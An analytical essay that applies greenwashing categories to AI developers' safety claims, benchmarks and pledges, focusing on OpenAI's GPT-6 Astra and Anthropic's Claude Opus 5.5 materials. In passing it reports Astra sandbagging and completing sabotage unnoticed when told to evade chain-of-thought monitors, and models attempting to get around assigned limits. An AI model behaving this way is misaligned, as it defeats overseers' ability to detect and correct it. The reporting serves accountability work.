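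Identifying these tactics takes very different kinds of evidence. Anyone can check whether a launch post uses "safety" to mean politeness, but perhaps only insiders know how much power the safety team has. It is also hard to tell whether a company chose an approach to safety because it is convenient or because the company thinks it is best. Ridiculing critics makes safety look less important rather than making the company look safer, but this may suit the company just as well.

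The second tactic also depends on a narrow definition of safety. Many researchers, including some who study safetywashing, count bias as a safety problem, and by their definition a company that reports a bias test under "safety" has used the word correctly. The 2023 essay suggests using more specific terms, such as "existential safety" for preventing human extinction or a similar catastrophe. These would show readers which kind of safety a company is claiming. Both essays provide terms for making accusations, but neither applies them to a set of companies.

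### Safetywashing in research

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) applied the word to research that presents an improvement in general ability as progress on safety. They suspected that many safety benchmarks, standard tests for comparing models, reward a model just for being more capable. If so, a company could raise its safety scores by training a larger model.

To check this, they collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, including mathematics and common-sense reasoning. They combined each model's 12 scores into a single number:

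Capability score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

Each z is the model's score on one test, adjusted so that all the tests have the same average and spread. The weights, w, come from principal component analysis, which finds the combination of scores on which the models differ most. The resulting combined score captured 70.8% of the variation among the chat models.

Next, they ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the Spearman correlation between the capability ranking and each safety ranking. The correlation is 100% if two rankings are identical, zero if they are unrelated and −100% if one is the reverse of the other. For comparison, scores on the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college admission tests, correlate at 81.5%. Ren and colleagues called anything below 40% low.

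In the results below, a higher benchmark score always means a safer model.

| What the benchmark tests | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Recognising everyday ethical norms | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Handling text written to confuse older models | ANLI | 81.5% |
| Treating groups equally in decisions | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% |
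| Resisting attempts to bypass safeguards ("jailbreaks") | Three sets of attacks | −28.4% to −42.8% |
| Not repeating the answer a user wants to hear | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge that could help make biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

Scores on about half of the safety benchmarks in the study closely tracked models' capability. On others, including WMDP, more capable models did worse. That is almost inevitable for WMDP, because it lowers a model's score for having hazardous knowledge.

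The choice of metric can matter as much as the topic. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70% of the time when it says it is 70% sure. One common measure, the Brier score, adds the calibration error to a second term that depends on accuracy. For a model that is always 70% sure and right 70% of the time, the calibration error is zero and the second term is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. For a model that is always 95% sure and right 95% of the time, the calibration error is also zero, but the second term is 0.95 × 0.05, or about 0.05. Lower scores are better, so the second model looks far better calibrated, although it is only more accurate. Across models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a measure of calibration error alone.

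A safety score can be accurate even if it correlates highly with capabilities. If more capable models repeat fewer misconceptions, their users do get better answers. But the developer's explanation for the improvement may be false. A developer that credits its safety work for a better TruthfulQA score may be like the clothing company that credits its inspections for a cleaner river when the river is cleaner because a dye works closed. Ren and colleagues therefore recommended that developers claim better safety only when it has improved by more than general progress would explain. They also cautioned that a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good.

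Ren and colleagues gave one example of a developer's reporting, which involved BBQ, a test of social bias. Some BBQ questions have answers stated in the text, and its creators intended these as a comparison for the ambiguous questions. Scores on these easier questions had a 76.8% correlation with capability, but Google DeepMind still reported them as a safety metric. Ren and colleagues also suggested three reasons for safetywashing: people assume that anything a safety team publishes is safety research, companies want to look responsible, and researchers want grants. They did not measure how often each reason applies.

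### What later studies found

The 2024 study tested models from the generation of Llama 2 and Mixtral, so its exact figures are out of date. Desai and colleagues later used 56 benchmarks, 39 of them for safety, to check whether tests that supposedly measure the same thing rank models in the same order. Tests of general abilities, such as reasoning, mostly did, but safety tests often didn't, especially those for bias, for refusing harmful requests and for detecting unsafe content. As Ren and colleagues had found, some safety tests correlated more closely with capability than with each other. The pattern was similar for models released before and after October 2024.

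BBQ is a test of bias, but its accuracy score correlated more with tests of reasoning than with other tests of bias. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must identify which of them is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model that answers "John" may be biased, or it may just be bad at reading. Desai and colleagues found that BBQ is often the only bias result in recent commercial releases, so readers could easily mistake evidence of good reasoning for evidence of fairness.

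Bias tests may disagree because "bias" covers several separate problems, so disagreement alone doesn't show that the tests are bad. But Desai and colleagues found that a shared scoring format predicted agreement between pairs of benchmarks better than a shared subject did. A developer could therefore appear to do well on one kind of safety partly because it chose tests with a convenient format.

*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) revisits nine measures from the 2024 data and describes them as "safetywashing-proof", because a model can't do well on them through capability alone. Except for the three jailbreak tests, most of the nine correlate only weakly with each other. So even without the tests that mainly reward capability, the remaining measures don't track a single quality that could be called safety.

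Wang and colleagues found that the link with capability can depend on the scoring rule. In R-Judge, one of their benchmarks, a model reads records of what AI agents did and decides whether each record is unsafe. The main score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records the model catches with how often it is right when it calls a record unsafe. A model that always answers "unsafe" scores 2p/(1 + p), where p is the fraction of records that are unsafe. In R-Judge, 52.7% of records are unsafe, so always answering "unsafe" scores 0.69. Five of the 21 tested models scored lower than that, even though all five could distinguish safe from unsafe records to some extent.

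On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, F1 had a correlation of 0.76 with MMLU, a test of general knowledge. When Wang and colleagues instead scored models on how many harmless records they recognised as harmless, the correlation was only 0.16. It had been 0.85 for the first nine models they tested and fell as they added others. All their samples were small, but this drop is a good reason not to treat one correlation as a permanent property of a benchmark.

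They also describe a case in which incompetence can look like safety. AgentHarm gives models harmful tasks and measures how much of each task they complete, so a model that attempts a harmful task and fails gets the same credit as one that refuses. Ren and colleagues worried about the opposite problem, that capability would be mistaken for safety.

### Safety washing in evaluation

*Safety Washing*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, uses its title as a term for current evaluation methods that systematically overestimate how safe language models are. It presents the term as new, although the 2022 essay had already proposed "safetywashing" as one word.

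The paper distinguishes five mechanisms that produce such overestimates. It also offers a mathematical framework for telling "structural decoupling" from ordinary distribution shift, in which a model is used in situations that differ from those in its tests. As a rough comparison, a car that pollutes more on cold mornings than in a warm laboratory shows ordinary shift, which a winter test would reveal. Structural decoupling more closely resembles the case of Volkswagen's diesels, where the test itself changed how the cars behaved.

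The paper combines the five mechanisms into a Safety Washing Index, a checklist that auditors could use, designed to meet four formal requirements. It supports each mechanism with other researchers' published results. These results can show that the mechanisms occur, but validating the index would also require showing that different auditors give the same model similar scores, and that models with worse scores are less safe in use than their test results suggested.

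This version of safetywashing doesn't require anyone to mislead on purpose. A developer may copy an inflated score into its system card in good faith. In that case, fixing the evaluation would help more than accusing the developer.

### Has anyone classified developers' safety statements?

Nobody appears to have applied any of these schemes to a sample of AI developers' safety statements. The closest examples are Ren and colleagues' remark about Google DeepMind and Desai and colleagues' observation about which bias results companies publish. Both concern the choice of benchmarks, which is only a small part of what developers say about safety.

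Unlike TerraChoice's list, the typologies of machinewashing and AI washing started from existing categories and added examples to illustrate them. Because those examples were chosen to fit a category, they can't show how many ordinary statements fit no category or how often a statement fits two.

| Scheme | What it classifies | Number of types | Source in greenwashing research | Evidence of testing |
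|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machinewashing | Communication and conduct about ethical AI | Five | Systematic comparison with the greenwashing literature | Illustrative examples |
| AI washing (Elsayed) | Claims to use AI | Six | A greenwashing counterpart for each type | Generic examples |
| Safetywashing by companies (the two essays) | Companies' and projects' image | Four tactics, in the 2023 essay | Analogy with well-known cases | A few examples |
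| Safetywashing in research (Ren and colleagues) | Safety benchmarks | None; a correlation for each benchmark | The analogy in the name | Dozens of models; later studies partly agree |
| Safety Washing Index (*Safety Washing*) | Evaluations of language models | Five mechanisms | A general analogy | Published results that support the mechanisms |

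## Do the seven sins sort statements about AI models?

TerraChoice wrote its questions for shoppers reading a few words on a package. A system card contains hundreds of statements, many about tests that most readers have never heard of. To sort these statements, a reader needs to turn each sin into a question about a safety claim and have a rule for claims that fit two sins.

Most of the statements tested here come from two launches in September 2026. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and its *Safety overview* (2026) summarises the safety of the launch in seven points. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September with a system card and a launch post, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026). Because these statements are strong candidates for each sin rather than a random sample, they can't show how often developers mislead. Google, Meta and xAI may also write differently.

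### Seven questions in a fixed order

A reader asks the questions below from top to bottom and places the statement under the first one that gets a "yes".

| Question about the statement | Category if yes |
|---|---|
| Is it unclear what finding would make the statement false? | Vagueness |
| Does a published record contradict it? | Fibbing |
| Does it suggest an outside endorsement that nobody gave? | False label |
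| Has the developer published no test or other evidence for it? | No proof |
| Would it be just as true of an unsafe model? | Irrelevance |
| Does the model look safe only next to a more dangerous one? | Lesser of two evils |
| Does it suggest that the model is safer overall but leave out a known way in which it is less safe? | Hidden trade-off |

Vagueness comes first because nobody can check a claim without knowing what it means. The hidden trade-off comes last because searching the other evidence for a drawback takes the most work. The order affects any count. TerraChoice put more than half of the claims it examined in 2007 under hidden trade-offs, whereas here a claim that is vague and also hides a trade-off counts only as vague. Comparing totals requires recording the later "yes" answers too.

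A definition or test result counts as provided even if the document only links to it, much as TerraChoice accepted explanations on a website. A drawback counts as disclosed only if it appears in the same passage as the favourable claim. The rule for drawbacks is stricter because readers can notice that a word is undefined and look for its definition, but they have no reason to look for a drawback they have never heard of.

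### Ten uses of "significant"

OpenAI uses "significant" or "significantly" ten times in the seven points of its overview. In one heading, it describes Astra as "significantly safer in higher-risk scenarios", which is a good candidate for the sin of vagueness. "Safer" could mean that the model refuses more often or that it gives less dangerous answers. "Significantly" could mean by a lot, or only by more than chance would explain.

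The text under the heading is more precise. OpenAI claims that Astra responds more safely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to difficult requests taken from real use and from red-teaming, in which people try to provoke bad behaviour. It also claims a "Pareto improvement" in handling unsafe requests safely and not refusing harmless ones, meaning that neither got worse and at least one got better. That claim passes the vagueness question, because a worse score on either measure would refute it. The heading passes too, but only because the text explains it.

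The overview contains one numerical comparison between the models. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. OpenAI doesn't give the number of flags in the overview, so "half" could mean 10 flags compared with 20, or 1,000 compared with 2,000.

The overview also gives no error rate for the flagging system, which matters because OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information in its written reasoning. Suppose each model seriously misbehaved 1,000 times, and the system caught 80% of Sol's cases but only 40% of Astra's. Flags would fall from 800 to 400 even though both models misbehaved equally often. The overview does not state how much the flags depended on written reasoning. OpenAI also has other evidence that Astra behaves better,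 including tests of whether it respects security boundaries, so the drop in flags may not be due to weaker monitoring.

*Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports Anthropic's claim that attempts to get around assigned limits were about 85% rarer with Opus 5.5 than with Opus 5 or Claude Mythos 5.1 in one evaluation. The company added that every attempt was of low severity and "self-reported". If that means the model disclosed its own attempts, a reader would want to know how the evaluators looked for attempts it didn't disclose.

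Both claims are specific, and both name the older model used as the baseline. They pass the proof question because each company published a test and a result, as a towel manufacturer might publish its own measurements. If the question required evidence that outsiders could reproduce, OpenAI's claim would fail, since outsiders don't have its internal tasks. Much of any system card would also fail, so readers would learn very little from a failure.

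### Outside testers and in-house levels

Anthropic's launch post states that external evaluators, including Frontier Design and METR, tested Opus 5.5 before release. The next sentence reports that the model did better on Anthropic's automated behavioural audit, which the company calls its most comprehensive alignment test, than any other model it had tested. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, had studied how the model might affect AI research and development, and the summary of METR (2026) states that it does not attempt to assess the model's alignment properties. A reader of the launch post could easily conclude, wrongly, that METR had confirmed the alignment result.

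This passage is the best candidate for a false label. In Anthropic's defence, both sentences are true, and Anthropic calls the audit "our" audit and never claims that METR took part in it. But the passage doesn't specify what either evaluator tested, and a few more words would have prevented any misunderstanding. Any such misunderstanding would come from placing the two sentences side by side, so showing that readers are misled would require an experiment like those with the French car advertisements. The system card's version is not a false label, because it mentions external testing directly after Anthropic's finding on AI research, which is what METR examined.

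Even a correct reference to an outside tester can suggest more independence than the tester had. METR drafted its summary on Opus 5.5, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR signed off on the final text. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, it worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post. METR states these terms at the top of both pages, but a launch post that only names METR omits them.

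Developers' own risk levels might also look like false labels. OpenAI's framework has levels called "High" and "Critical". Anthropic uses CB-1 for capabilities related to making known chemical and biological weapons, and CB-2 for those related to making new ones. These names sound like a standards body's grades, but each company writes the scale, runs the tests and awards the grade itself, as SC Johnson did with Greenlist.

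OpenAI is open about the grade being its own, and describes Astra as its first model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity "under our Preparedness Framework". Critical means that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. In a post on its security measures, OpenAI wrote that it required its strictest safeguards for work involving Astra because the models might be at the Critical level, and that a significant number of workloads remained paused until they met the new standard. Because the grade announces a danger and had practical consequences, it is closer to a hazard warning than to an eco-label, and it passes the test for false labels.

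"Not CB-2" differs because it is a favourable grade, and the company that benefits from it can move the threshold. In spring 2026, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Claude Opus 4.8* that Anthropic had changed what a model must be able to do to count as CB-2. It was no longer enough for the model to significantly help people who want to make new weapons; it now had to "functionally substitute for scarce human expertise". Mowshowitz called the new threshold strictly harder to reach and was unpersuaded by Anthropic's reasons for the change. The table of contents of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updated thresholds for novel weapons and for the automation of AI research. The first may be the change Mowshowitz described.

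A developer may have good reasons to revise a threshold as it learns more, and the name CB-2 still doesn't suggest an outside endorsement. But a reader who sees "not CB-2" in two system cards can't assume that both models passed the same test. TerraChoice's hidden trade-off had the same problem between 2009 and 2010.

### True of an unsafe model too

The launch post describes Opus 5.5 as Anthropic's first release "since we called for pacing the frontier". This refers to an essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who wants AI development to go slowly enough for safety practices to stay ahead of it. The description is true, but it only dates the model relative to that essay.

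Only Anthropic could make this claim, so TerraChoice's own test would not flag it as irrelevant, just as it did not flag "the greenest product ever made". The reworded question does flag it, because the sentence would be just as true if Opus 5.5 were unsafe. Anthropic could reply that it meant the sentence as context, not evidence. The question also flags the bare statement that outsiders tested the model, which seems right, since readers need the result. A comparable statement, that Opus 5.5 has the same expanded biological safeguards as Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, passes because models can differ in their safeguards, which affect what a user can do.

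Many statements could fall under the next category, the lesser of two evils, because developers often assess a new model by comparing it with a stronger one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concludes that the model doesn't advance the capability frontier beyond the company's most capable model. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 argues that the model is not more capable overall than Fable 5, which Anthropic had rated as posing very low alignment risk, and that Opus 5 shows no new concerning alignment properties.

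Such comparisons can be good arguments, since a weaker model may add little danger if a more capable one is already in use. The argument is worse if the company kept the stronger model from the public because of its dangers, since the weaker model may then be the most dangerous one the public can use. Mowshowitz raised this worry about Opus 4.8 but didn't think it applied, because in his view Anthropic had judged the stronger model acceptable except for its cyber capabilities. He still called it a pattern to watch for.

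A comparison with an earlier model also repeats any mistake in that model's rating. Anthropic published the Opus 5 card on 24 July, and three weeks later it raised its overall rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". A reader who had accepted the "very low" rating because of the comparison with Fable 5 then had to reconsider the ratings of both models.

Anthropic has also rated some models as riskier than earlier ones. In the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, it rated the alignment risk as very low, "though higher than for previous Sonnet models". In its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, it called the overall risk very low but higher than for earlier models, and said it would have to speed up its work on mitigations to keep risks low. Both statements pass because they compare the model with safer ones and state the difference.

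Someone who thinks nobody should build such models will apply this category to every statement about them, as a non-smoker might apply it to every organic cigarette. The reworded question covers only the comparison in the statement, which avoids this problem but leaves no way to record that person's objection.

### The trade-off that OpenAI disclosed

Many AI models write out intermediate steps before they answer or act. Developers call these steps the chain of thought and use monitoring systems to search them for signs of misbehaviour. A model is less monitorable if it can misbehave without leaving such signs.

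Before the Astra launch, OpenAI announced that it would deploy the model with additional monitoring of its chain of thought to "rapidly detect and contain potentially misaligned actions". Gizmodo quotes this statement and calls it vague. It might also count as a hidden trade-off, because additional monitoring helps less if the chain of thought reveals less. OpenAI may not have had its final results at the time, but readers would have expected Astra to be easier to supervise than Sol.

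The documents released at launch corrected this impression. The overview's fifth point is headed "GPT‑6 Astra's monitorability has decreased relative to GPT‑5.6 Sol". OpenAI found that Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When researchers instructed it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected and could sometimes complete sabotage tasks unnoticed.

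OpenAI also gave reasons not to overstate the problem. The findings came largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. It saw no evidence that Astra hides messages in ordinary-looking text, and in its other tests, Astra broke security and safety restrictions less often than Sol. OpenAI still concluded that models of this class could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions, and that it needs ways to check alignment that don't depend on reading the chain of thought.

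This disclosure counts strongly against a hidden trade-off. The unfavourable point comes directly after the favourable one about wider monitoring, so anyone who reads about the monitors also learns that they have become less reliable. Still, the overview's wording is a little gentler than the Astra system card's. The card, as The Stack quotes it, describes a "substantial decrease" in monitorability, while the overview's heading has no adjective, despite the ten uses of "significant" elsewhere. OpenAI repeats the overview's longer explanation in its system card, so a reader of either document gets the main facts.

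The overview doesn't mention another concern. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped Transformers, which run a model's calculations through the same layers repeatedly. Several safety experts were alarmed because they feared that other companies would copy and extend the technique until people could no longer read any of a model's reasoning steps. They were not necessarily alarmed that it made Astra's own reasoning harder to follow. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting organisation, told OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki that others might go further even if OpenAI did not. The hidden trade-off doesn't cover this concern well, because it compares one property of a model with another, while the experts were worried about the model's influence on the rest of the industry.

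The launch post for Opus 5.5 is a better candidate. Its opening paragraph on safety reports the best audit scores of any model to date, fewer hard-to-reverse actions and better resistance to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. The paragraph also concedes that either the testing or the model "still has limits" (the wording is ambiguous) and refers readers to the system card. The card reports that Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model Anthropic compared in its tests of agents.

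Under the rule about passages, the paragraph leaves out a relevant drawback, because a general remark about limits doesn't cover refusals. Anthropic could answer that it ran those tests without the extra safeguards it uses in production, so customers might never notice the difference, and that it published the result the same day in a linked document. A reader who thinks a link is enough will pass the paragraph, but would also have to accept a detergent label that praises the bottle's recycled plastic and gives a web address for the rest.

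### False statements and the law in California

The clearest cases of fibbing are minor, though it should be the easiest category to apply. The launch post credits Opus 5.5 with "the best scores of any model to date" on the behavioural audit. *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* (Franzen, 2026) describes the result as better than recent Claude models on nearly every measure, across roughly 2,000 scenarios. "Nearly every" implies at least one exception, so the post's claim is true if it refers to the results as a whole but not if it refers to every score. Franzen's narrower wording avoids that ambiguity and would not count as fibbing.

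Mowshowitz made a more pointed accusation about the CB-2 threshold, writing that Anthropic calls the new wording a revision in its policy but a clarification in the Opus 4.8 system card. If the new threshold is harder to reach, "revision" is accurate and the card contradicts the policy. But Anthropic might regard the new wording as a better statement of what it had always meant, in which case the change could be both a revision and a clarification.

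In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) corrected an undisputed error that had made its own models look riskier than it thought they were. The summary of its system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 had given the alignment risk as "low", but the body of the card said "very low". The answer to the question about contradictory records is still "yes", which shows why the label "fibbing" shouldn't imply a motive. In the same list of corrections, Anthropic admitted that it had described a grading change it hadn't yet made in the test runs whose scores it published.

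California has had a legal standard for some of these statements since January 2026. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) bars developers of the most advanced models from making a "materially false or misleading" statement about catastrophic risk from those models or about how they manage it. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer. Roughly, a catastrophic risk is the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. The incident must also have one of a few causes, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or a model's escape from its developer's control.

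Unlike the seven questions, the law doesn't cover a claim that a model respects age limits, even if the claim is false. But the word "misleading" can cover a true statement that leaves out something important, which would count as a hidden trade-off under the seven questions. The word "materially" excludes trivial errors, and the mistaken "low" might well be trivial, since it exaggerated the risk.

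SB 53 also makes an exception for statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. It doesn't protect a developer that had no sensible basis for an honest belief, or one that knew its plausible statement was wrong. The exception therefore depends partly on intent, which the seven questions leave out, and partly on how carefully the developer checked.

A disclosure in the August Risk Report shows how the second condition could matter. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the classifiers meant to stop models from helping with biological weapons did not run on chats with contractors from May 2025 to April 2026. Suppose a developer in this position had announced during those months that its filters covered all use. The statement would have been false, and it would have concerned catastrophic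 risk. If nobody at the company knew of the gap, it would presumably have been made in good faith, and the dispute would be over whether a reasonable developer would have checked before saying "all". The announcement is hypothetical, and nothing here implies that Anthropic, which reported the gap itself, broke the law.

### The Opus 5.5 system card, finding by finding

The summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 makes claims about AI research, chemical and biological weapons, and alignment. These claims appear within a few paragraphs, but their support differs considerably.

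Anthropic states that the model is far from substituting for its scientists and engineers in AI research. It also reports that, by its own measures, AI has not doubled the speed of its development work for any sustained period. The claim about speed is fairly precise because a sustained doubling would refute it, provided that Anthropic can separate the effect of AI from the effects of new staff or more computing power. Anthropic adds that external testing produced consistent findings.

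The word "consistent" is well chosen, because a test can be consistent with a finding without being able to distinguish an acceleration of 1.8 times from one of 2.2 times. METR asked whether Opus 5.5 would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. It had access to the model for ten business days and used five tasks, including a restricted version of a competition to train a small language model quickly. METR called the evaluation preliminary and wrote that it was not meant to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies.

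The claim passes all seven questions, but the evidence behind it has become weaker. A commentary for security specialists, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company kept its rating for automated research at "low" with less conviction, because its best task-based tests have saturated, meaning that models already score too high for the tests to show whether the next model is better. In *Claude Opus 5*, a review of the card for the previous model, Mowshowitz complained that Anthropic was "going on vibes" and showed no sign of fixing the tests. His criticism is too strong for Opus 5.5, given the internal measures of pace and METR's tasks, but both critics identify a weakness that the proof question can't detect, because it covers only whether evidence exists.

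Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as having CB-1 but not CB-2 weapons capabilities. It reasons that the model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 across the tests and did not improve on several of the weaknesses that had disqualified Mythos 5.1 from CB-2. Those weaknesses limit the model's ability to "substitute for scarce human expertise", wording that Mowshowitz criticised in the spring.

Anthropic compares Opus 5.5 with Mythos 5.1, which it had also placed below the threshold, so the argument doesn't make a dangerous model look good beside a worse one, although it resembles the sin of the lesser of two evils. If the judgement of Mythos 5.1 was wrong, the judgement of Opus 5.5 probably is too. The summary mentions no outside testing for this finding. The claim passes the seven questions, and Anthropic kept the expanded biological safeguards despite judging the model "not CB-2".

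The *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published three weeks earlier, explains why the same model has different safeguards in different versions. Fable 5.1 is for general use and has protections that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. A statement about what a model can do therefore needs to specify the version, as the Opus 5.5 summary mostly does.

The same summary contains several less prominent statements:

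| Statement about Opus 5.5 | Result of the questions |
|---|---|
| Anthropic sees no indication that it can develop novel offensive cyber capabilities | Passes, though its value depends on how hard Anthropic looked |
| Anthropic has found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak | Passes if the card defines "critical-severity"; otherwise vague |
| It gave harmless responses slightly less often than Opus 5 to single requests, mainly about illegal substances | Passes; unfavourable |
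| In longer conversations it improved on biological weapons and got worse on surveillance and influence operations | Passes; states both sides of a trade-off |
| It helped most often with legitimate and dual-use security tasks, and refused malicious requests least often | Passes; states both sides in one sentence |

This page shows little sign of selective disclosure by Anthropic. Given the same facts, the launch post may contain a hidden trade-off, so the result depends heavily on which document a coder reads.

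The finding on alignment is the hardest to classify. Anthropic writes that its overall assessment, set out in its August Risk Report, "remains that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment is low". The summary gives no probability or definition of "low", so the reader has to turn to the 186-page report.

In the linked report, the "low" rating is the conclusion of an argument with eight main claims. One is that models are "unlikely" to have strong covert capabilities, and another is that unknown severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely". In a supporting claim, Anthropic calls it only "somewhat unlikely" that the training processes produced unknown pervasive misalignment. The headings that state these claims use other graded words to explain "low", and none gives a number. The report also has sections on definitions, its own limitations and the overall risk, so a reader who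 follows the link learns much more than the word "low" conveys. Because linked explanations count under the coding rule, this is enough to avoid a clear "yes" for vagueness, though a coder who wanted to know what rate of disasters would prove the rating wrong could reasonably disagree.

It is also unclear how much risk differs between grades. Anthropic used "very low" for both Mythos Preview and Sonnet 5 while acknowledging that each was riskier than its predecessors, so risk can rise without changing the grade. The summary for Mythos 5 mistakenly said "low" instead of "very low", and readers could not have noticed the error from the wording alone.

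The Risk Report is also older than Opus 5.5, which appeared in September. It covers the period up to 15 July and concentrates on Mythos 5 and an unreleased system called Model 2. Anthropic therefore applies an earlier argument to a new model, with the new card's alignment tests as support. Claude itself reviewed the risk assessment in a section of the Risk Report, but that isn't an outside check. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) provide one from METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and call their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it, but the reviewers report no redactions and no changes to their conclusions. The review came out four weeks after Opus 5.5 but examines the August argument, so it doesn't test the new model.

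The word "remains" is accurate if the comparison starts in August. If it starts with the Opus 5 card in July, the rating rises from "very low" to "low" between one Opus model and the next, although Anthropic advertises the newer one as the best it has ever tested for alignment. The higher rating and the alignment claim can both be true, because the chance of a catastrophe also depends on what a model can do and how well its safeguards work.

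## Do the company-level categories sort AI developers' promises and conduct?

To apply a company-level category, a critic has to compare what a developer promised with what it did. AI developers have made a few promises specific enough to check, and journalists, former employees and outside evaluators have documented some of what the developers did afterward. The cases below are well-known disputes, so they can't show how often developers keep their promises.

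### Twenty per cent of what?

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to look for ways to control AI systems smarter than all humans combined. It promised the team computing power for its experiments: "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Ten months later the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left the company, and OpenAI disbanded the team.

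Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn (2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*) that the team never received anything close to the promised 20% and that executives routinely turned down its requests for extra chips. They spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs or their shares, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". According to a summary by Tech Brew, *The New Yorker* reported in 2026 that the team's share was around 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware.

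This looks like policy-practice decoupling, in which a company adopts a policy and doesn't carry it out. But one of Kahn's sources said that nobody ever told the team how to calculate the 20%, and suggested three readings. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute by July 2023. The pledge could then have meant any of the following:

| Reading | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
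| 20% in each year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 5% in each year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Most of it at the end | 2 | 2 | 2 | 14 |

If the reported 1% to 2% refers to the same 100 units, OpenAI fell short in the first year on two of the readings but roughly kept to the third, which also gives it until July 2027 to deliver the rest. The third reading is hard to take seriously, though, because OpenAI disbanded the team about two years before the year in which most of the compute would have arrived.

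In August 2024 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, restated the promise in a post reproduced in Engadget's *OpenAI vows to provide the US government early access* (2024). He wrote that "as we said last july" the company would allocate at least 20% of its computing resources to "safety efforts across the entire company". According to a note attached to the post, which TechRadar's *Will OpenAI sharing future AI models early with the government* discusses, the original allocation was for the team whose leaders had left. "Safety efforts" could include filters on a chatbot as well as research on systems that don't exist yet. OpenAI may well have met this broader promise, but only its internal accounts could show that.

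The same percentage appeared again two years later, when *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reported OpenAI's estimate of the extra compute its new monitoring needs to supervise models. The estimate doesn't show how much compute goes to alignment research. The monitoring compute could count under Altman's 2024 wording, but not under the 2023 announcement.

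The sources' account fits policy-practice decoupling well. The pledge was also vague, and its vagueness makes the decoupling harder to prove.

### Evaluators with an employee's access

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, and Anthropic promised to give them the same access as employees. Altman said OpenAI would do the same. By the end of November both companies had begun doing so, but on very different terms.

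Anthropic first named Accenture, a consulting firm. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic acknowledged that nobody had yet settled standards for funding evaluators, and said it was also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money.

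On 15 October Anthropic gave six METR employees company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as its own risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that METR can publish without prior approval. Anthropic may ask METR to remove only a few kinds of information, such as customer data and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly what kind of material it removed and whether it agreed, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic also encouraged its staff to talk to the METR team as they would to colleagues. Other evaluators get less, such as the biosafety group SecureBio, which conducts narrow reviews and needs Anthropic's permission to publish the results.

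OpenAI announced its programme a month later in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose four assessors:

| Assessor | Task | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could covertly work against OpenAI and whether its safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities, but only within that run |
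| Transluce | Examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no publication of results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Analyse models' inner workings to monitor and debug training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers; publishes some findings |

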